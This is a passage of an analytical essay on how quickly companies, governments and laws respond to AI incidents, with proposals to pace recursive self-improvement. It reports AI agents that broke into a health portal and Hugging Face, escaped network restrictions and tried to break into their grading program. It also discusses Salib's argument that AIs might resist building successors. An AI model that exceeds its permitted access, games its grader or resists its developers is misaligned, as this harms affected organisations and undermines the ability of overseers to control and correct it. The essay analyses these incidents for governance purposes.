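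| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 22 September | 95 |
| The prime minister announces the breach | 24 September | 97 |

Accounts usually say that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, but it was already 19 June in Australia, so using one time zone for both dates gives 83 days. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the documents do.

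Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach while it was happening. OpenAI found it up to 54 days later, during a review of billions of past agent runs, then waited at least 29 days before sending the email.

That email went to a public inbox for security tips. The responsible minister said that staff looked at the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Staff opened OpenAI's message on a Friday afternoon, about 35 hours after it arrived, and began checking it the following Monday. A weekend may also have slowed the response at Hugging Face. The agents moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

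Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between someone detecting a security flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is roughly right, an attacker who learned of the flaw at the same time as Services Australia could have had about three times as long as they needed to exploit it before anyone opened the email.

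The agency took the portal offline a week before the government was confident it knew what the agent had done. That was sensible, and fairly easy because the site only published statistics. A hospital would find it much harder to switch off its patient records while it waited for a technical briefing.

Information also moved slowly inside the government. Officials rated the breach as low impact, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only after a staffer in the minister's office asked whether anyone had told the institute. The staffer suggested telling it because "we will get asked when they were advised".

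### Choosing when to disclose

Some of the delay before the public learns of an incident is deliberate. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

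On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents. According to news coverage that an Australian official quoted at the time, OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a slower track, with an initial notice as soon as possible, so the incidents that matter most to outsiders can take the longest to become public. Some of this delay is justified because announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. That does not explain why OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia privately.

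Anthropic took a similar time to go public. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The earliest incidents happened in April, three to four months before the disclosure.

OpenAI's next recorded response was faster. On 20 September an agent got past network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. The announcement came at most five days after the incident, compared with up to 29 days for the pause announced in August. Two decisions are too few to tell whether the company had learned from what happened in July or found the second decision easier because it had already made a similar one under public pressure.

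All these figures probably understate how long people take to notice problems, because they leave out the incidents that nobody has noticed yet, which have the longest delays. For example, a list compiled in July would not have included the Medicare breach.

### How long laws take

Lawmakers take years to act. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models in August 2026, more than five years later. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that time. The RAISE Act, New York's safety law for developers of the most advanced models, passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028.

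Australia moved quickly by comparison. On 10 November, 61 days after OpenAI's email, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that under the published text of the third recommendation, the government only has to "consider" compulsory AI incident reports with a deadline. The government did not release the review's findings and has not said how long the deadline would be. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the legislation is due in 2027, and that until then companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

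In the meantime, OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government doesn't expect the company to face legal consequences for the breach.

A law that takes years to pass can still speed up later responses if it sets a deadline. New York's act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. If a similar rule had applied to the Medicare breach, and had covered a case that minor, it would have cut the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email to three. But the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so the 54 days before OpenAI noticed would not have changed, and the total delay would still have been 57 days.

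### Response times and the pace of capability

METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, and the best ECI score has risen by about 15 points a year. The last two columns of the table use these rates to convert each delay into AI progress. They assume that both rates hold steady throughout, which is a strong assumption for the rows about laws.

| Delay | Length | Doublings of the time horizon | ECI points |
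|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July to stopping the tests | 5.6 hours | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June to stopping the tests | 22 days | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Tracing the attack to announcing a training pause | 29 days | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 84 days, as reported | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic's April incidents to disclosure | 3 to 4 months | 0.7 to 1 | 3.7 to 4.9 |
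| Medicare breach to accepting the review | 144 days | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Hugging Face attack to the Illinois audits | 17.6 months or more | 4.4 or more | 22 or more |
| Vote on the RAISE Act to its start date | 18.6 months | 4.7 | 23 |

Companies and agencies responded within one doubling of the length of tasks that AI could complete half the time, while laws took more than four doublings. During the 84 days of the Medicare case, these tasks would have become about 60 per cent longer. The 3.5 ECI points are about a fifth of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Between the vote on the RAISE Act and its start date, the tasks would have become about 25 times as long.

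Eighty-eight days passed before Services Australia closed the portal. That is well within the theoretical limit of 5.8 months for correcting something that doubles every four months, but five times as long as Stein's rule of thumb allows. It is uncertain whether either figure applies, because both concern the growth of the problem itself, and nobody has shown that the number or severity of such incidents doubles as quickly as the time horizon. Harm could grow more slowly if defences also improve, or faster if a small gain in ability lets agents get past a barrier that previously stopped them.

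Public scores also understate the capability of the models that a company's staff have to deal with. An unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's staff were responding to a system that outsiders could not yet have measured.

How fast AI capabilities improve hardly matters within a single incident. The models did not improve during the four and a half days that the agents were active at Hugging Face, and OpenAI began to stop the tests only six days after that activity ended. In the Medicare case, the agent had finished months before anyone looked. These responses could make a repetition less likely, which is enough when the damage is small and people get another chance, but they could not have limited an attack that did irreversible harm the first time.

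None of the incidents was runaway self-improvement. The agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, and nothing in the records suggests that they designed better successors. But OpenAI's report does describe something closer to a feedback loop between generations of models. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had trained while earlier agents were using the old one and accessing the internet without permission. If they picked up the habit in training, a fault that people left uncorrected in May shaped the behaviour of a model that attacked another company in July.

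People have to respond to faults of this kind before the next model is trained on the results. Training a leading model took about three months in 2025, and the Medicare breach went unreported for almost as long.

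## Proposals to slow the cycle or speed the response

Some proposals for managing recursive self-improvement would lengthen the cycle to give people more time to find faults in one AI model before it helps build the next. Others would help people respond sooner. A few rely on limits within the process itself, which would slow it without anyone acting.

### A waiting period before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend that time on alignment (making AI behave as people intend).

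*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. They could use the model for safety work in the meantime. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Amodei says could become longer.

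If training takes about three months, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle from 90 days to 150 and, under the simple growth formula, raise the doubling time by two-thirds. A 14-day wait would raise it by 16 per cent.

In practice the effect would be smaller, because companies would carry on their research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research speeds up. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The 126-day delay is about a third of the extra year that Amodei hoped for. If the delay stayed at 2.1 times the wait, gaining a full year would take a wait of almost six months.

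The wait also doesn't delay improvements that need no new model, such as better tools for an existing one. The two-speed model used earlier for Pesce's delays shows how much this matters. Each improvement again leads to 1.2 further ones, with a slow step of 26 weeks and a fast step of one week. In the third column, the slow step is 60 days longer.

| Share of improvements that take the slow step | Doubling time without the wait | Doubling time with the wait | Increase |
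|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 68 weeks | 90 weeks | 32 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 47 weeks | 62 weeks | 31 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 16 weeks | 20 weeks | 23 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 7.8 weeks | 8.3 weeks | 6 per cent |

The waiting period has the least effect on the fastest loop, where people need it most. A law could also cover the software around a model, but a company may change that software every day, and regulators would find those changes much harder to detect than a new model.

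The wait would still give people time to inspect each model before it helps build the next. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI published its full account 44 days after the attack ended. Either would fit into a 60-day wait, but only the six-day investigation would fit into a 14-day one.

A fixed wait also stops the cycle from shrinking toward zero. If progress came only from new models and each doubled capability, a 60-day wait would keep the doubling time above 60 days even if training became almost instant. Continuous correction could then work with a response time of up to 87 days. With a 14-day wait, the limit would be 20 days, slightly less time than OpenAI took to stop its tests after the alert of 27 June.

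The exemption for safety work would be hard to police, because a better method of finding an AI's mistakes makes the AI safer but can also help a company train a more capable successor.

### Speed limits and capability thresholds

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists other possible restrictions, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. Ord doesn't argue for any of them, but control theory suggests how strict a monthly limit would have to be. Suppose a risk grows in step with capability and people take τ months to respond. Continuous correction can work only if the monthly increase g satisfies

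ln(1 + g) < 1/τ

Stein's rule of thumb requires a growth rate ten times lower.

| Response time | Highest monthly increase in theory | By Stein's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 640 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 1 month | 170 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 3 months | 40 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| 6 months | 18 per cent | 1.7 per cent |

METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, an increase of 19 per cent a month. If a risk grew that fast, people who needed three months to respond could keep up in theory but would have no comfortable margin.

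Regulators would first have to choose a scale for measuring capability. Ord warns that such measurements are rough, while a feedback loop near a threshold is very sensitive to small differences. A monthly limit would be especially awkward for a company that releases a much better model twice a year and nothing in between.

Amodei proposes setting thresholds for capability instead of capping computing power. Regulators could block a model that passed a threshold if its safety had not improved to match. Unlike a fixed waiting period, the block would last until the safety work was done. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for the thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency.

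A threshold of this kind acts as an emergency stop. If regulators set it at an eighth of the dangerous level, they have a year to act if the risk doubles every four months, but only six months if it doubles every two. To keep the same amount of time, they would have to lower the threshold as progress sped up.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Some critics want a ban, and Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. A ban avoids the need to correct a fast process while it runs, but regulators would still need a way to tell that a planned system was too powerful before anyone built it.

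Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because people would lose its benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a 126-day delay would lead to the deaths of some patients who would otherwise have lived. The delay is justified only if people use it to reduce a larger risk, so his question about what they would do with the time also applies to his own proposal.

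Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wants to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will postpone the training again if the improvements are inadequate in January. A single postponement delays progress but does not change its doubling time, so it helps only if the company corrects faults that would otherwise have carried over.

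### Earlier warning

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. This would take little effort, since companies already know when they start and finish training. If the times fell quickly, regulators would know they had to respond faster, perhaps before benchmark scores made this obvious.

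Generation times don't show how strong the feedback is. To show that, companies could publish their managers' answers to the questions Cunningham and colleagues suggest about the value of extra researchers and computing power. Both kinds of report would depend on the companies' honesty, and they may have commercial reasons to keep such figures secret.

Amodei's September plan would give outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies, similar to an employee's, as supervisors sometimes have at banks. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to accept them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

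Evaluators inside a company can study models before the public sees them. If they notice a problem four months before a model's release, and the risk doubles every four months, they gain one doubling time for an emergency stop. Earlier notice helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Evaluators would have needed the authority to stop the test, or a regulator who could act on their report within days. Amodei's second principle would let regulators block training and internal use as well as public release.

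In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection is strongest when a company chooses its own evaluators and controls what they publish. It is weaker against binding rules, and Amodei now says that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

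### Preparing a response in advance

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 people had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison).

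The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause, so granting the request would not by itself lengthen any cycle. It would shorten a later response, because governments and companies would already have worked out how to slow down. New York's safety law took effect more than 18 months after the legislature's vote, so preparation could save a great deal of time.

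OpenAI endorsed this reasoning as a company. Its statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to slow it. But the quoted passage includes no criterion for recognizing that point. Without an agreed trigger, companies could have all the necessary tools and still spend months arguing about whether to use them.

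The statement calls for international tools, while the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. One government can probably act sooner than several, but its rules would not bind developers abroad.

### Insurance

Pesce wants insurers to do some of the regulating because they can change prices much faster than legislatures can change laws. Some car insurers already adjust premiums every month based on how a customer drives. From the 1760s, surveyors for Lloyd's Register graded ships, and owners of ships with poor grades paid ruinous premiums. Before laws required sprinklers, fire insurers offered discounts for them.

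An insurer of AI systems would ask its customers Pesce's questions about cycle length and human approval. It would charge higher premiums to customers with fewer checks, and it would refuse to cover a system that retrained continuously without human approval. Pesce also wants insurers to count how many customers use the same model, because one fault could produce claims from all of them at once.

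Monthly pricing would speed up decisions about countermeasures, but an insurer first has to know that something is wrong. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach in its own records. An insurer who relied on those records could not have raised the premium any sooner. Premiums also have a limited effect on a company that expects enormous profits from getting ahead.

Pesce acknowledges that the scheme could fail in several ways. Insurers have little data on how AI systems fail together, and an insurer that misjudges the risk could collapse when its customers need it. In 2008 the US government committed $182 billion to rescue AIG, which had sold protection against mortgage losses to banks across the financial system. Some losses would be too large for all insurers combined, so governments would have to cover them, as the US government agreed in 1957 to do for nuclear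 accidents. Armies and other state bodies insure themselves, so the scheme would not cover some of the most powerful systems.

Insurers can refuse to cover a company, but they can't stop it from operating without cover. A legislature would have to make insurance compulsory, and Pesce accepts that this is a decision for the state. Insurance prices could then change quickly, but the law might take years to pass.

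### Using AI to check AI

AI could also speed the response by doing safety research. Under Amodei's proposal, a new model could do this during its waiting period while capability research continued with an older one. If the new model made safety researchers twice as fast, they could do 120 days' work in a 60-day wait. Speeding up both kinds of research equally would bring safety solutions sooner, but AI would be as capable when they arrived as it would have been without the speedup.

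People understand the newest model least. If it has a hidden fault, it might miss the same fault in its successor or help conceal it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to break into the program that graded them. Anthropic restricts the exemption to models it has judged safe for internal use, but it has to make that judgement near the start of the inspection.

Using several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two AI systems each miss one fault in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only one fault in a hundred. If they learned from the same data and miss the same faults, the second may add nothing, and one fault in ten still gets through. Pesce therefore recommends varied checkers, kept separate from the systems they check.

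Pesce's fixed program for checking mathematical proofs can confirm that software meets a precise description, but it can't determine whether the description matches what people wanted, which is the question much of alignment concerns.

### Limits within the process

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for limits that would rule out singular growth. Their measures include caps on electrical power, limits on how fast a system may run, and evaluation gates, which are tests that an AI has to pass before it can continue to improve. Let I be capability and v(I) the fastest improvement that these measures allow at each level. The shortest time in which capability could rise from I₀ to infinity is

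∫ dI/v(I), from I₀ to infinity

If this integral is infinite, growth can't be singular. The integral is infinite when v(I) is I, which allows at most exponential growth, but finite when v(I) is I².

That guarantee doesn't establish whether people can keep up, because a quantity that doubles every day also satisfies it. Jafari and colleagues' controls can also keep capability below a chosen level, which would protect people better if someone knew what level to choose.

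A power cap also limits only one input to research. It would slow the cycle a lot if research needs ever more experiments, but much less if AI researchers can make do with fewer. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting estimates leave both possibilities open.

Jafari and colleagues assume that a single score captures capability and that the underlying process changes smoothly. They leave random events, sudden jumps and interactions between several AIs to later work, although new models arrive in jumps and hundreds of agents worked together in the Hugging Face attack. Their score depends on how close an AI's errors come to the lowest possible level on a fixed set of tests. If those levels are right, the score has a maximum and can't reach infinity. A gate that relied on it would stop registering progress once an AI had mastered the tests.

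The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that AI itself could limit self-improvement, because a more capable successor could threaten its predecessor for the same reasons that advanced AI could threaten people. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a better version and gives it a copy of its own goal. If each counts only the clips it makes itself, the successor has a reason to get rid of its predecessor and take its resources.

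The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising this danger, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks AI will probably recognise the danger before it can align a successor. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the choice is left to AIs. Competition might push them to continue, but he cites research suggesting that AIs can cooperate more easily than people.

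Such reluctance would damp the cycle at any speed, but only until an AI could align successors with its own goals, whether or not people shared those goals. Companies also decide whether to build the next model, and they would probably retrain an AI that refused to help. Anthropic's index shows Claude doing more of this research, which doesn't fit the prediction well, although today's models may lack lasting goals to protect. If AIs cooperated to resist improvement, they would also be resisting their developers, which is itself a loss of control.

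### Rivals who keep going

Several of these proposals would slow a company that adopted them alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. In Gould and Bostock's model, a company that waited 60 days while its rivals didn't could lose first place to any rival less than about four months behind. With a 14-day wait, only a rival less than about five weeks behind could overtake it.

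Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes an exception to a voluntary speed limit, allowing a company to exceed it if keeping to it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception makes the commitment easier to make, but the commitment could then fail in the race it was meant to prevent, because if two companies each consider the other less cautious, neither slows down.

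Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them could prevent some misuse, but it would not slow the feedback loop if companies kept using the models internally. Outsiders would also know less about the capabilities they had to respond to.

A binding agreement needs a way to detect cheating. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, modelled loosely on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the company wants to slow down. Even if all parties were sincere, an agreement would be hard to check, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what an AI is working on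 inside a data centre. Embedded evaluators could help, but every participating country would have to admit them.

Neither the US nor China, the two countries whose governments matter most, supported Amodei's September plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. The plan gives that reading some support because it combines cooperation on safety with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Amodei wants to keep China from overtaking American companies while they slow down, but the restrictions also give China less reason to cooperate.

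Governments have since accepted some of the less demanding measures. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, recommends steps similar to using embedded evaluators. The United States has also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The 60-to-90-day wait remains a proposal, and Anthropic describes its own 14-day version as an experiment that it may not continue.
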